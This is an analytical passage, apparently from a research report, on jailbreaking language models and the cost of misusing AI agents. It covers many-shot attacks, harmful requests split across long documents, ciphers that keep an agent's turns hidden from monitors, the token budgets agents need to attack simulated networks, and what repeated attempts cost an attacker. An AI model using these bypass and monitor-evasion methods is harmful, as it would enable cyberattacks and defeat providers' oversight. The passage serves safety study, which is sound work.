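The left side is the average negative log-probability of a harmful response, so a lower value means the response is more likely. C sets how unlikely the response is at the start, α sets how quickly the value falls as examples are added, and K is the level below which the value never falls. As an invented example, let C be 10, α be 0.5 and K be zero. With one example in the context, the value is 10, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 0.005%. With 100 examples, it is 1, or about 37%.

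Models also followed power laws when they learned harmless tasks from examples in the prompt. Anil and colleagues therefore suspect that the attack exploits in-context learning, a model's general ability to pick up patterns from its input. If so, the vulnerability would be hard to remove without making the model less useful. This would also explain why the attack needed fewer examples to work on larger models in the Claude 2.0 family, since those models learned faster from their input.

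Safety training raised C but left α roughly unchanged, even when the training included the attack itself. In the invented case, doubling C to 20 raises the number of examples the attacker needs to reach 37% from 100 to 400. A long enough prompt would therefore still succeed, but this is an extrapolation, because the targeted training used at most ten examples per prompt and the tests of the supervised version used at most 30.

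Anthropic noted that a shorter context limit would be the simplest complete fix, but didn't want to take long inputs away from other users. Changing the prompt before it reached the model looked more promising. Against an attack with 205 examples, adding warnings before and after the user's text cut the success rate from 61% to 2%. Adding examples of refusals before the user's text only cut the rate to 54%.

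### Later models

Meta reported in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) that it had effectively neutralised attacks with up to 256 examples. Outside tests of its small Llama 3.1 8B are less favourable. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) reproduced the power law on that model, and *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured a peak attack success rate of 63.5%.

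Commercial models resisted the attack better. Chen and colleagues found that it worked about 10% of the time on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. An attack that escalates gradually over a conversation succeeded against GPT-4o on 46% of the requests in one benchmark and all of them in another. Filling the context with examples is probably no longer the best way for an attacker to use it, at least against models like these.

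Chen and colleagues also found that, in two small open models, the internal activity for a fixed harmful request moved steadily towards the pattern for harmless requests as the number of examples rose from one to 16. They argue that the examples act like temporary fine-tuning, though their derivation relies on approximations.

Their defence adds one fixed example of a refusal after the user's text. It brought the success rate of many-shot attacks below 5% on all four models in the main test, took about 0.05 seconds, and hardly increased refusals of harmless requests. On Llama 3.1 8B, the attack still worked 58% of the time when the refusal was at the start of the context, but only 4.2% of the time when it was at the end. This may explain why Anil and colleagues saw so little benefit from putting refusals before the user's text. Chen and colleagues tested their defence against existing attacks,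 and someone who knew about the added example might find a way around it.

It's less clear that these attacks work because their examples are harmful. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, tested open Llama and Qwen models with up to 128,000 tokens. Total length predicted success better than the number of examples did, and harmless examples or even meaningless text often worked as well as harmful examples. Success tended to peak at 512 to 1,024 tokens, fall, and rise again near the models' context limit.

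Harmful examples alone do not easily explain these results. But the main experiments also used an instruction designed to weaken the model's safeguards. With an ordinary instruction, the models mostly resisted until the context was nearly full. The added text may mostly have made the jailbreak instruction more effective.

### Requests spread through a document

In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues tested 15 models on 100 harmful requests from a public benchmark. They placed each request, whole or in pieces, at random points in text from books, and ended every prompt with the same neutral question. The inputs had no added text, 16,000 tokens or 64,000 tokens. Each request came in four versions, which required different kinds of reasoning:

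- **Direct retrieval:** the whole request appears in one place, and the model only has to find it.
- **Single-hop aggregation:** the model combines two complementary pieces.
- **Chain reasoning:** the model follows three pieces, each of which depends on the one before.
- **Multi-hop deductive reasoning:** the model has four pieces and must infer an unstated idea that connects them.

The table gives the average share of responses that Fu and colleagues counted as safe.

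| Version | No added text | 16,000 tokens | 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct retrieval | 100% | 96% | 95% |
| Single-hop aggregation | 60% | 46% | 45% |
| Chain reasoning | 54% | 43% | 41% |
| Multi-hop deductive reasoning | 52% | 40% | 40% |

Most of the drop in refusals came from splitting the request. With no added text, refusal rates for the split versions averaged 44 percentage points below the rate for the whole request. Lengthening the context to 64,000 tokens lowered them by another 14 points, nearly all within the first 16,000 tokens, while the rate for the whole request fell by about 5 points.

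The rates in the table include partial compliance as well as refusals, so actual refusals must have been rarer. An automated judge scored each response from 1 to 5, and only a 5, meaning full compliance, counted as unsafe. In one published example, gpt-oss-20b walked through a software exploit with some warnings attached, scored 4, and counted as safe.

The effect of length also varied widely between models. Averaged over the three split versions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 81% safe with no added text to 52% at 64,000 tokens, and Gemini 3 Pro fell from 35% to 15%. GPT-5.2 fell only from 85% to 78%. Three of the 15 models became safer with length, including Qwen3-Next-80B, which rose from 44% to 60%. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have since released stronger models, so these percentages may well be out of date.

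To test whether models miss the harm because they miss some of the pieces, Fu and colleagues split up harmless requests in the same way and asked three of the models to reassemble them. Gemini 3 Flash succeeded 95% to 100% of the time at every length, yet at 64,000 tokens only 2% of its responses to the harmful single-hop and chain versions were safe.

To answer the question, the model has to find and combine the pieces. To refuse, it also has to judge what it has assembled, and nothing in the question prompts it to do that. Safety training probably gives it much more practice with explicitly harmful requests than with requests like this.

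These percentages may overstate how much the attacker gains. The pieces could include specific technical details, so a model that complied was often writing up information the attacker had supplied. The multi-hop version is the closest to real assistance because the model has to contribute a missing idea.

Fu and colleagues found that extra safety training made a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model safer on the split requests but also made it refuse far more harmless prompts. They tested two published methods. The first raised the average share of safe responses to these requests from 34% to 82%, and the second raised it to 55%. The share of harmless prompts the model refused rose from 1.6% to 41% with the first method and to 36% with the second.

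### Reasoning effort against context length

Fu and colleagues also varied the reasoning effort of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b. The table gives the share of safe responses, averaged over the three split versions.

| Input | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added text | 72% | 91% | 92% |
| 64,000 tokens | 12% | 40% | 63% |

More reasoning made the model safer at both lengths, especially with the long input. But the model was still less safe at high effort with 64,000 tokens of added text than at low effort with none. An attacker who controls both settings would get the most compliance from a long document at low effort, where 88% of responses were unsafe.

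High effort would help this attacker only if it made the answers much better. With 64,000 tokens of context, high effort cuts the share of unsafe answers from 88% to 37%, so each unsafe answer would have to be about 2.4 times as likely to work to make up for the loss. On graduate-level science questions, maximum thinking multiplied the accuracy of the jailbroken Claude Opus 4.6 by less than 1.4, even after correcting for guessing. The models and tasks are different, but the gap between 2.4 and 1.4 is large enough to suggest that a minimum effort setting would offer some protection here.

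The reasoning chains of the smaller gpt-oss-20b suggest why effort helps. At 16,000 tokens and low effort, the model assembled the request without recognising the harm in 73% of cases and complied with a warning in another 20%. At high effort, those shares fell to 13% and 10%. The average reasoning chain grew from 311 characters to 3,884.

Reassembling the request and judging it may compete for a limited amount of reasoning, much as decoding a cipher seems to compete with solving the problem. This would also fit the flat results Wu and colleagues got when they put harmful requests directly to open models, since extra reasoning has less to uncover when the harm is obvious. But Fu and colleagues only observed the reasoning chains, so they can't rule out other reasons for the improvement.

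### What a long input costs the attacker

Long inputs can also make a model worse at the task. Among the jailbreaks tested on Claude, those that added more text tended to reduce accuracy more. *When Refusals Fail* (Hadeliya, Jauhar et al., 2025) measured how long inputs affect both refusals and task performance in agents that use simulated tools to carry out harmful and harmless tasks. Most tests added up to 200,000 tokens of filler.

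When filler was added to its context, GPT-4.1-nano, which accepts a million tokens, went from refusing about 5% of harmful tasks to refusing about 40%, and its score on harmless tasks fell from 80% to 40%. The refusal rate of Grok 4 Fast, which accepts two million tokens, instead fell from about 80% with no filler to a much lower rate with 200,000 tokens. The paper gives that lower rate as about 10% in one place and half the original rate in another. At 200,000 tokens, the model also scored zero on harmless tasks. It had no capability left after bypass, so the useful-yield formula gives the attacker a yield of zero despite the higher chance of bypass.

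Hadeliya and colleagues obtained these figures by placing random tokens after the task as filler. Coherent filler degraded GPT-4.1-nano less, and an attacker who wanted working results would probably not use random tokens. Even with random filler, DeepSeek-V3.1 lost only about 10 points on harmless tasks. Some of the added refusals may also be due more to confusion than to caution.

How much a long context hurts a model's performance depends heavily on the task. In tests by Fu and colleagues, models could still combine a few harmless pieces almost perfectly at 64,000 tokens. Running a series of tools in the right order is much harder. A long context is therefore a poor way to misuse an agent on a task with many steps, but it may hinder an attacker little when a single written answer is enough.

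A long input might also be easier to notice, since providers can easily count input tokens. But length alone is a poor warning sign because many honest customers paste in whole books or codebases. Many-shot prompts have a repetitive structure that a filter can look for, but Anil and colleagues found that changing the format hardly altered how quickly the attack strengthened with more examples.

A request spread through a document is harder to detect from its form. An independent model checked 300 of the split requests and found that 161 had at least one piece that hinted at harm. A filter that read each passage separately would have had nothing to flag in the other 139. A classifier that reads the whole exchange, including the answer, is more likely to catch the request, because a useful answer has to state what the input concealed.

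### Contexts of a million tokens

The longest inputs in the study by Fu and colleagues would fill only about 6% of the context window of Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Hadeliya and colleagues gave one model, GPT-4.1-nano, 800,000 tokens. It refused less often than at 200,000 tokens, but it was also worse at the tasks. Nobody seems to have published a similar test near the context limit of a current frontier model. Refusal rates moved in opposite directions in GPT-4.1-nano and Grok 4 Fast, so a provider can't safely extrapolate from short inputs or from another company's model.

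*CyberDualEval* (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra on 50 cybersecurity tasks, each divided into phases. The model either started each phase afresh or kept the text from earlier phases, which added about 330,000 tokens of reading to one phase. Keeping the text lowered the rate of correct refusals by 3.9 percentage points and didn't change how often the model helped when it should. With 50 tasks, a difference that small could easily be due to chance. The extra text was a record of the model's earlier work on the same task, so the test is better evidence of whether refusals weaken over a long session than of whether a document written to defeat them would work.

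## How larger token budgets and tools change what a misused agent can do

An agent uses far more tokens than a model that answers one question, because it works in a loop. The model reads the task and everything that has happened so far, then chooses an action, such as running a command. The scaffold runs it and adds the result to the context, and the model reads the whole context again. An agent whose context averages 100,000 tokens will use 10 million tokens in about 100 actions, even if it writes only a few hundred new tokens each time.

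The loop helps because the agent doesn't have to get everything right on the first try. If its program crashes, it can read the error message and fix the mistake. An attacker who gets past the safeguards can pay for as many of these corrections as the agent can use.

### How a scaffold turns tokens into capability

Much of the evidence on large token budgets comes from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models for dangerous abilities. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at AISI and elsewhere, tested agents on five public benchmarks with a deliberately simple scaffold and budgets of between 5 and 30 million tokens per attempt. The agents could run code on the programming and mathematics benchmarks. When the context passed 130,000 tokens, the scaffold replaced earlier turns with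 a summary written by the model, so the agent could keep working long after its context window would otherwise have filled.

The agents could also submit up to 999 answers per attempt, though a second model ended the attempt after three equivalent submissions in a row. Resubmission raised scores on all five benchmarks, by 6 to 17 percentage points. Most of the gain usually came within a few submissions, since the models soon started repeating themselves.

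The scaffold told the agent whether each answer was right in half of the attempts and only acknowledged the submission in the other half. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many subjects, resubmission added 25.2 points with this feedback and 9.3 points without it. Feedback also helped on one of the software benchmarks but made no significant difference on the other three.

Hackers get this kind of feedback automatically, because they can see whether a stolen password works. Someone who wants a laboratory procedure has no answer key and wouldn't know which of a model's submissions to use. McFadyen and colleagues gave credit if any submission was right, so even their scores without feedback somewhat overstate how much the model would help such a person. When the researchers counted only the first or last submission, scores fell on most benchmarks. The largest drop was on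 HealthBench, a medical benchmark, where models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

### The cyber ranges

AISI measures hacking ability partly with cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to attack without human help. The Last Ones simulates a company network of about 20 machines, and the attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking full control of it. Cooling Tower simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system.

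In March 2026, AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reported results for seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With 10 million tokens, the average number of steps completed on The Last Ones rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o, the oldest model, to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6, the newest. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59% and required no particular technical skill from the operator. Each doubling of the budget added about the same number of steps, and the gains showed no sign of levelling off.

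At 100 million tokens, Opus 4.6 completed about 16 steps on average, about six more than with a tenth of the tokens. At a fixed budget, 18 months of new models had added eight steps. The comparison is rough because the steps aren't equally hard, but a customer could make up much of the difference between an old model and a new one by paying for more tokens.

No model finished either range in that study. The best run completed 22 of the 32 steps. AISI estimated that a human expert would need about 6 hours for those steps and 14 hours for the whole attack, though it has since raised the second estimate to 20 hours. On Cooling Tower, the newest models averaged fewer than two of the seven steps.

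Both results were soon out of date. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of the same model finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also finished The Last Ones in three of ten attempts.

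No model tested in AISI's *More compute, more capability* could finish The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens. A test capped at 10 million would have found no completions, even by models that could take over the whole network more than half the time with a larger budget.

Extra tokens seem to help most when a model can almost do the task. McFadyen and colleagues found that three of the five models they looked at on The Last Ones were still improving as they approached 100 million tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest of the five, had levelled off, probably because it had reached a step it couldn't do. The later version of Mythos Preview had also levelled off, but at a high score.

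By December 2026, AISI had a much harder range, Zero Energy, which took five months to build and secure. The older ranges contained a deliberately planted route for the attacker, and Zero Energy had none. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both of those OpenAI models broke in on every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the details:

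| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models formed hypotheses about the network, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen before in its ranges. However, Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start and that no security team was watching the network.

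A better model can also make a long run cheaper. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost about 60% less than GPT-6 Astra's, so a spending limit that would have stopped most attacks using the older model might stop few using the newer one.

### Where more tokens help and where they don't

McFadyen and colleagues also used existing results from The Last Ones and from 71 of AISI's shorter hacking exercises. This brought the study to seven benchmarks and 12 models, though only two models were tested on all seven. The table shows the results on the five public benchmarks when they raised the token budget above the level typical of published tests. The gains are averages over six models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

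| Benchmark | Subject | Typical budget (tokens) | Extended budget (tokens) | Gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | Command-line tasks | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Real software projects | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
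| HealthBench | Medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on the first two benchmarks varied greatly between models, and the FrontierMath result comes from only 12 problems. Scores on the two software benchmarks rose little because their typical budgets were already large. AISI reports that performance on them rose by about 25% from 1 million to 10 million tokens. All ten models tested on the hacking exercises were still improving at 50 million tokens.

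HealthBench is the real exception, because the score hardly changed when the token budget grew about 600-fold. Every model levelled off within 16,000 tokens. The models had no tools on this benchmark and no way to test their advice, so they may have run out of relevant knowledge. McFadyen and colleagues also suggest that the automated grader may not have recognised better answers, or that the scaffold may not have suited the task.

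Splitting the budget into ten short, independent attempts instead of one long one raised the share of HealthBench tasks with at least one above-average answer from 50% to 78%. The models could evidently produce better answers, but someone still had to pick them out. On the software and mathematics benchmarks, the same split added only 3 to 6 points, because each attempt needed a lot of tokens to make progress. The newest models sometimes did worse with a split budget. An attacker with a strong model and a long technical task would probably do best with one long run, at least until that run gets stuck.

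These results suggest that a larger budget helps a hacking agent much more than it helps someone who wants advice that neither they nor the model can check. Some biology can be checked, though, because an agent can run some of the computational work. None of the seven benchmarks tests dangerous biology or chemistry, so HealthBench is only an analogy for those fields.

Newer models also tend to make better use of large budgets. AISI estimates each model's time horizon, defined here as the length of hacking task, in human working time, that the model completes 80% of the time. One recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens to about 4 hours with 50 million. For the strongest models, the same increase raised it from roughly 2 hours to 14. Newer models improved mostly by solving harder tasks and solving them more reliably, rather than by using fewer tokens. However,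 they do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks.

### Whether harder tasks simply use more compute

A sceptic could reply that this isn't special to AI agents, since a person also needs longer to do a bigger job. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* makes this argument about AI progress in general, and proposes comparing the cost of the compute with what a human would charge for the same task. If an agent uses ten times more tokens on a task that takes a person ten times longer, its cost relative to the human's hasn't changed. Redwood reserves the term "inference scaling" for cases where performance improves because the agent spends a larger fraction of the human cost.

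AISI has data that partly support the objection. It took 211 software tasks and 78 hacking exercises and looked at the cheapest successful run on each. The tokens needed followed a power law:

tokens needed ≈ a × (human time)^b, with b between about 0.7 and 1.0

Here a is a constant. If b is 1, a task that takes a person twice as long needs twice as many tokens. If b is 0.7, it needs about 1.6 times as many, so the agent uses slightly fewer tokens per hour of human work as tasks get longer. AISI's rough guide is thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour-long task and billions for a week-long task. These numbers rise faster than the formula allows, so they are best read as orders of magnitude. The Last Ones fits fairly well, needing at least 30 million tokens for 20 hours of expert work, or 1.5 million per hour.

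The formula describes the most efficient success by any model and leaves out tasks that no model solved. An ordinary run can be much less efficient. On The Last Ones, Opus 4.6 used about 1 million tokens per step for the first 10 million tokens, then about 15 million per step for the next 90 million. AISI's original estimates imply that each of the last ten steps takes people, on average, only about three times as long as each of the first 22. So much of the extra budget probably went to dead ends and repeated attempts, which is inference scaling in Redwood's sense.

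The distinction matters a lot for forecasting but less for misuse. Progress that depends on spending an ever larger fraction of the human cost will eventually stop being worthwhile. But an agent with 100 million tokens can finish attacks that it couldn't finish with 10 million, whether the tokens go on necessary work or on recovering from mistakes. Providers can still use the objection to roughly estimate the token budget an attack needs from how long it would take a person.

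### What a run costs

These budgets are cheap. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that test runs on the shorter hacking exercises, each allowed up to 50 million tokens, cost about $10 on average and never as much as $60. The average was presumably this low because many runs finished early.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that using a full 100 million tokens on a cyber range costs roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. That is less than a dollar per million tokens, probably because most of the tokens are text the agent rereads, which providers usually bill at a discount. Two Chinese open-weight models cost less, at an estimated $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5 on the cyber range The Last Ones, while the DeepSeek model did worse than Sonnet 4.5.

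At a hypothetical rate of $100 an hour, an expert would charge $2,000 for the 20 hours that The Last Ones takes. The $85 run is about 4% of that. Opus 4.6 never finished the range, and AISI's figures don't include the cost of a run with Mythos Preview, but even a run that cost ten times as much would be cheaper than the expert.

AISI and the security company Irregular found that the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed, was lowest at intermediate budgets. It was high at small budgets because almost nothing succeeded. It rose again at large budgets because money went to runs in which the model had already made a fatal mistake or hit a problem it couldn't solve. An attacker could avoid some of that waste by watching each run and stopping it when the model gets stuck.

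Cost therefore does little to protect a network from a capable model. It might discourage someone who wants to attack thousands of targets, but $168 is a small expense for a criminal who expects a ransom.

### The bypass comes first

The ranges measure capability after bypass, which means the chance of bypass in the useful-yield formula is set to one, so none of these figures gives the chance that a customer could get a protected model to carry out such an attack. AISI switched off the cyber safeguards for the Zero Energy tests and states that the results don't reflect performance in public deployment, where safeguards are engaged.

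Safeguards may also be more likely to stop long runs, because each turn gives the model another chance to refuse and the classifiers more text to check. Suppose the safeguards have a 0.1% chance of stopping the agent at each turn. A run of 100 turns would get through 90% of the time, but a run of 1,000 turns only 37% of the time. To make up for this, the longer run would have to be about 2.5 times as likely to succeed once past the safeguards. On The Last Ones it easily would be, since agents with small budgets never finish the attack. The calculation treats the turns as independent, which probably overstates the chance of stopping a long run, because a classifier that has misjudged the first ten turns may well misjudge the next ten for the same reason.

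People have got agents past this stage. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes hackers who built a scaffold around a commercial coding agent and tricked the model into believing it was doing defensive security testing. Hacking is particularly open to this kind of deception because attackers and professional testers do much of the same work. With open-weight models, refusals can be trivial to bypass. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's hacking exercises, and AISI got around this by repeating the request a few times.

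The attacker also has to avoid detection by the victim. The older ranges had no defenders, gave the model access to the network at the start, and imposed no penalty for setting off alarms. According to *Sovereign by necessity?*, in March 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre considered attacks by the models of the time noisy and fairly easy to detect. That judgement predates Mythos Preview and both Astra models. Zero Energy had stronger security controls, but no team was watching for attacks, so it couldn't show whether the newer models are harder to detect.

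### What a jailbreak costs an agent

AISI tested agents without a jailbreak. An attacker on a protected service needs one, and it may interfere with the agent's work. Zhu and colleagues, who measured the jailbreak tax on single questions, also ran a preliminary experiment with agents. They used an internal Anthropic benchmark in which a research agent does open-ended biology tasks by calling tools, delegating work to other agents and writing a final answer. The model was a version of Claude Opus 4.6 trained to be helpful without the usual refusals, so refusals are unlikely to explain a lower score.

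Without a jailbreak, the agent scored 58.6% on average over 30 tasks. Nine jailbreaks, five of them ciphers, cut that score by an average of 40%, to about 35%. The same model lost only 8% to 15% on single questions. If handling a disguised request competes with reasoning, an agent should lose more, because it has to do both at every step.

The ciphers also left much of the agent's work readable. When Zhu and colleagues used them unchanged, the agent decoded its instructions once and then did everything else in plain text, which an outside monitor would notice. They adapted the ciphers so that the agent would keep writing in cipher, but it only partly complied. Depending on the cipher, between about a quarter and three quarters of its turns stayed readable, excluding web searches, which it had to make in plain text.

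A provider that monitors whole sessions has more chances to catch a misused agent than a single disguised question, because the agent keeps producing text that a classifier can read. Suppose a run has 40 turns and a monitor has a 10% chance of recognising misuse in each readable turn. It catches the run about 65% of the time if a quarter of the turns are readable, and about 96% of the time if three quarters are. Real monitors might do worse, because a readable turn can look harmless by itself. For example, a search for a common laboratory method reveals little unless the monitor also knows what the agent is trying to do.

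A determined attacker would probably lose less than 40%. Zhu and colleagues adapted attacks that people had designed for single questions, and they did not search for the best adaptation. They attribute one of the large losses to a conflict between the jailbreak and the task instructions, rather than to reduced ability, and an attacker could fix that conflict. Losses also varied widely around the average. One of the nine jailbreaks lowered the agent's score by less than 2%, and an attacker needs only one that works. Newer models may also lose less, as they did on single questions.

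On the other hand, an attacker who had to keep the entire run in code might lose more than 40%, because the agents in this experiment did much of their work in ordinary text. The 40% figure describes neither a well-hidden attack nor a well-optimised one, so Zhu and colleagues call it preliminary. It also comes from only one model and 30 tasks.

The researchers didn't vary the token budget, so nobody knows how much of the lost performance an attacker could recover with more tokens. If the 59% gain from AISI's range applied to this agent, ten times as many tokens would raise it from 60% to about 95% of its original score (0.60 × 1.59). This is only an illustration, because the 59% gain was in hacking steps rather than biology scores, and the jailbreak might also change how well the agent uses extra tokens. The longer run would also give a monitor additional readable turns to check.

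## What repeated attempts cost an attacker

A model that refuses a request once may answer it on a later attempt, as DeepSeek V4-Pro did in AISI's tests. An attack success rate is therefore not very informative without the number of attempts allowed.

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon et al., 2026) compares two attacks on Vicuna-7B, a small open model, using 50 harmful requests. An attack that rewrites the request succeeded on 64% of them with up to 25 attempts at each, while one that wraps the request in a fictional scenario succeeded on 32% with a single attempt at each. When both attacks had at most five attempts, the fictional scenario succeeded on 66% and rewriting on 16%. The second comparison also gave the rewriting attack one starting point instead of five, so the number of attempts may not explain the whole reversal.

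In another test, Llama 2 7B received 50 harmful requests in plain words, without a jailbreak. With one answer per request, none of the three grading methods found a success. With 100 answers per request, the strictest method found at least one success on half of the requests, and an informal check by hand put the figure at about 42%. A grader that only looked for refusal phrases counted a success on every request, although some of the answers were incoherent.

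Grading errors add up over repeated attempts, just as real successes do. If a grader wrongly passes 1% of useless answers, it has a 63% chance of passing at least one of 100 useless answers. A study that allows many attempts therefore needs a much more accurate grader than a study that allows only one.

### From a success rate to a price

Suppose that every attempt succeeds with the same probability p, whatever happened on earlier attempts. The chance of at least one success then follows the same kind of formula as the chance of a harmful token in a reasoning chain:

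P(success within n attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If p is 1%, one attempt succeeds 1% of the time, but 90 attempts produce at least one success about 60% of the time. On average, the attacker needs 1/p attempts to get the first success, so

expected cost per success = cost per attempt ÷ p

As an invented example, if p is 2% and each attempt costs $0.05, the attacker needs 50 attempts on average and spends an average of $2.50. Five cents is a realistic price for a short exchange with a leading model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, so an exchange with 1,000 tokens of each costs 4.8 cents.

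An unlucky attacker will pay more than the average. After 50 attempts, an attacker still has a 36% chance of not having succeeded, and reaching a 95% chance of success takes 149 attempts, or about $7.45.

Real attackers also spend money on requests they eventually abandon. *TRACE* (2026) includes this money by dividing the average spending per request, failures included, by the share of requests that succeed. Dividing the resulting price per success by the price for an undefended model shows how many times more expensive a defence makes each success. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) proposes a smaller correction, which reduces the score of a slow success by at most 20%. An attack that always uses its whole budget would still score 0.8 per success, so this metric hardly distinguishes cheap attacks from expensive ones.

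These formulas give the cost of a working answer only if p is the chance that an attempt produces one. If 2% is instead the chance that an attempt gets past the safeguards, and 40% of the resulting answers work, the cost of a working answer rises from $2.50 to $6.25. Someone who has to test each answer in a laboratory could easily spend more on the tests than on all the queries.

### When attempts are not independent

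The simple formula can overestimate how often repeated attacks succeed. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong prompt-injection attacks from Gray Swan's benchmark succeeded against that model 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. Starting from 4.7%, the formula predicts 38% for ten attempts, which is fairly close, but 99% for 100.

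The gap was similar for its successor, Claude Opus 4.6. VentureBeat reports that when the model operated a graphical interface with extended thinking on, attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% with 200. At 17.8% per attempt, the formula gives a success rate above 99% after 25 attempts. Extra safeguards lowered the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%. In a coding environment, attacks never succeeded, even with 200 attempts.

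The usual explanation is that some targets are much easier than others. Suppose one request in five has a 10% chance of success per attempt and the other four never succeed, however many times the attacker tries. The average is still 2%, but after 100 attempts at each request the attacker has succeeded on only 20% of the requests, not the 87% that the formula gives.

Whether this matters depends on what the attacker wants, as Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) show in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*. If the attacker picks a new request at random every time and doesn't care which one works, each attempt has the same average chance and the simple formula holds. If the attacker keeps trying one request, they derive a slower law for large n:

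share of requests that still resist after n attempts ≈ C × n^(−α)

C is a constant, and α is smaller when more of the requests are very resistant. If α is 0.5, the attacker has to make four times as many attempts to halve the share of requests that still fail. Someone who needs one particular piece of information faces this slow decline, so the average success rate on a benchmark can make their task look much easier than it is.

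*Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes this power law. It uses a different distribution of request difficulty, with fewer extremely resistant requests, and finds that the measured success rates don't follow a clean power law. If that is right, extrapolating the power law from a hundred attempts to many thousands would tend to underestimate a very patient attacker's chance of success.

Attackers can also vary their method. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, ran 36 variants of one attack on 100 requests to Mistral-7B, an open model. The best variant succeeded on 81% of the requests and the average variant on about 16%, but for every request, at least one variant succeeded. A model that refuses a request however often one variant is repeated may comply under another, so an attacker who has failed many times will probably do better by changing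 the attack than by repeating it.

Attempts can also affect each other directly. An attacker who learns from refusals becomes more likely to succeed with each attempt, so dividing by the initial p overstates the cost. A provider that notices the failures and closes the account lowers the chance of success.

### Measuring the cost in computing

*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) measures an attacker's effort in floating-point operations (FLOPs), the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs. The idea comes from cryptography, where engineers judge a system by how much work it takes to break. For each attack, the paper adds up the computing used by the target model, any model that helps the attacker, and a judge model that checks the answers. Its risk-compute curve plots the share of requests on which the attack succeeds against the average computing used per request.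 The paper summarises the curve by the compute to 50% risk, which is the average computing per request at which the attack first succeeds on half of the requests.

The study tested ten open models with up to 8 billion parameters on two public benchmarks, allowing at most ten attempts per request. It used three kinds of attack. The gradient-based attack needs the model's weights to calculate changes to the prompt. In the iterative attack, a second model rewrites the prompt after each failure. The template attack disguises the request with ready-made templates.

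The table shows the compute to 50% risk, in trillions of operations (TFLOPs), for some of these models on 200 requests from one benchmark. Tulu 3 is an open model whose developers released a version from each stage of training.

| Model | Gradient-based | Iterative | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 20.0 | 15.5 | 8.2 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 173.7 | 33.9 | 13.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 399.7 | 38.9 | 22.8 |
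| Tulu 3 8B, after training on example answers | not reached | not reached | 52.4 |
| Tulu 3 8B, after training on preferences | 521.2 | 79.9 | 40.9 |
| Tulu 3 8B, final version | 503.6 | 72.4 | 25.7 |

The gradient-based attack cost 20 times as much on the largest Qwen2.5 model as on the smallest, while the template attack cost only 2.8 times as much. The smaller increase matters more because an attacker will normally choose the cheapest attack that works. Within ten attempts, templates still succeeded on 94% of requests to the 7B model, compared with 99% for the 0.5B model.

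Neither ratio cleanly measures how much harder the larger model is to jailbreak. Much of the 20-fold rise comes from the larger model having about 15 times as many parameters, which makes each operation on it take about 15 times as much compute. For templates, most of the 8.2 TFLOPs seems to come from the judge, since a 0.5B model needs only about 0.3 TFLOPs to write a typical answer, or about 3 TFLOPs for ten. The judge is the same size whichever model is under attack, which keeps the ratio low.

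The total compute is also very small. A gradient-based run on all 200 requests took three to ten hours on a single graphics processor, or at most three minutes per request on average. A 20-fold increase in so little compute would deter almost nobody.

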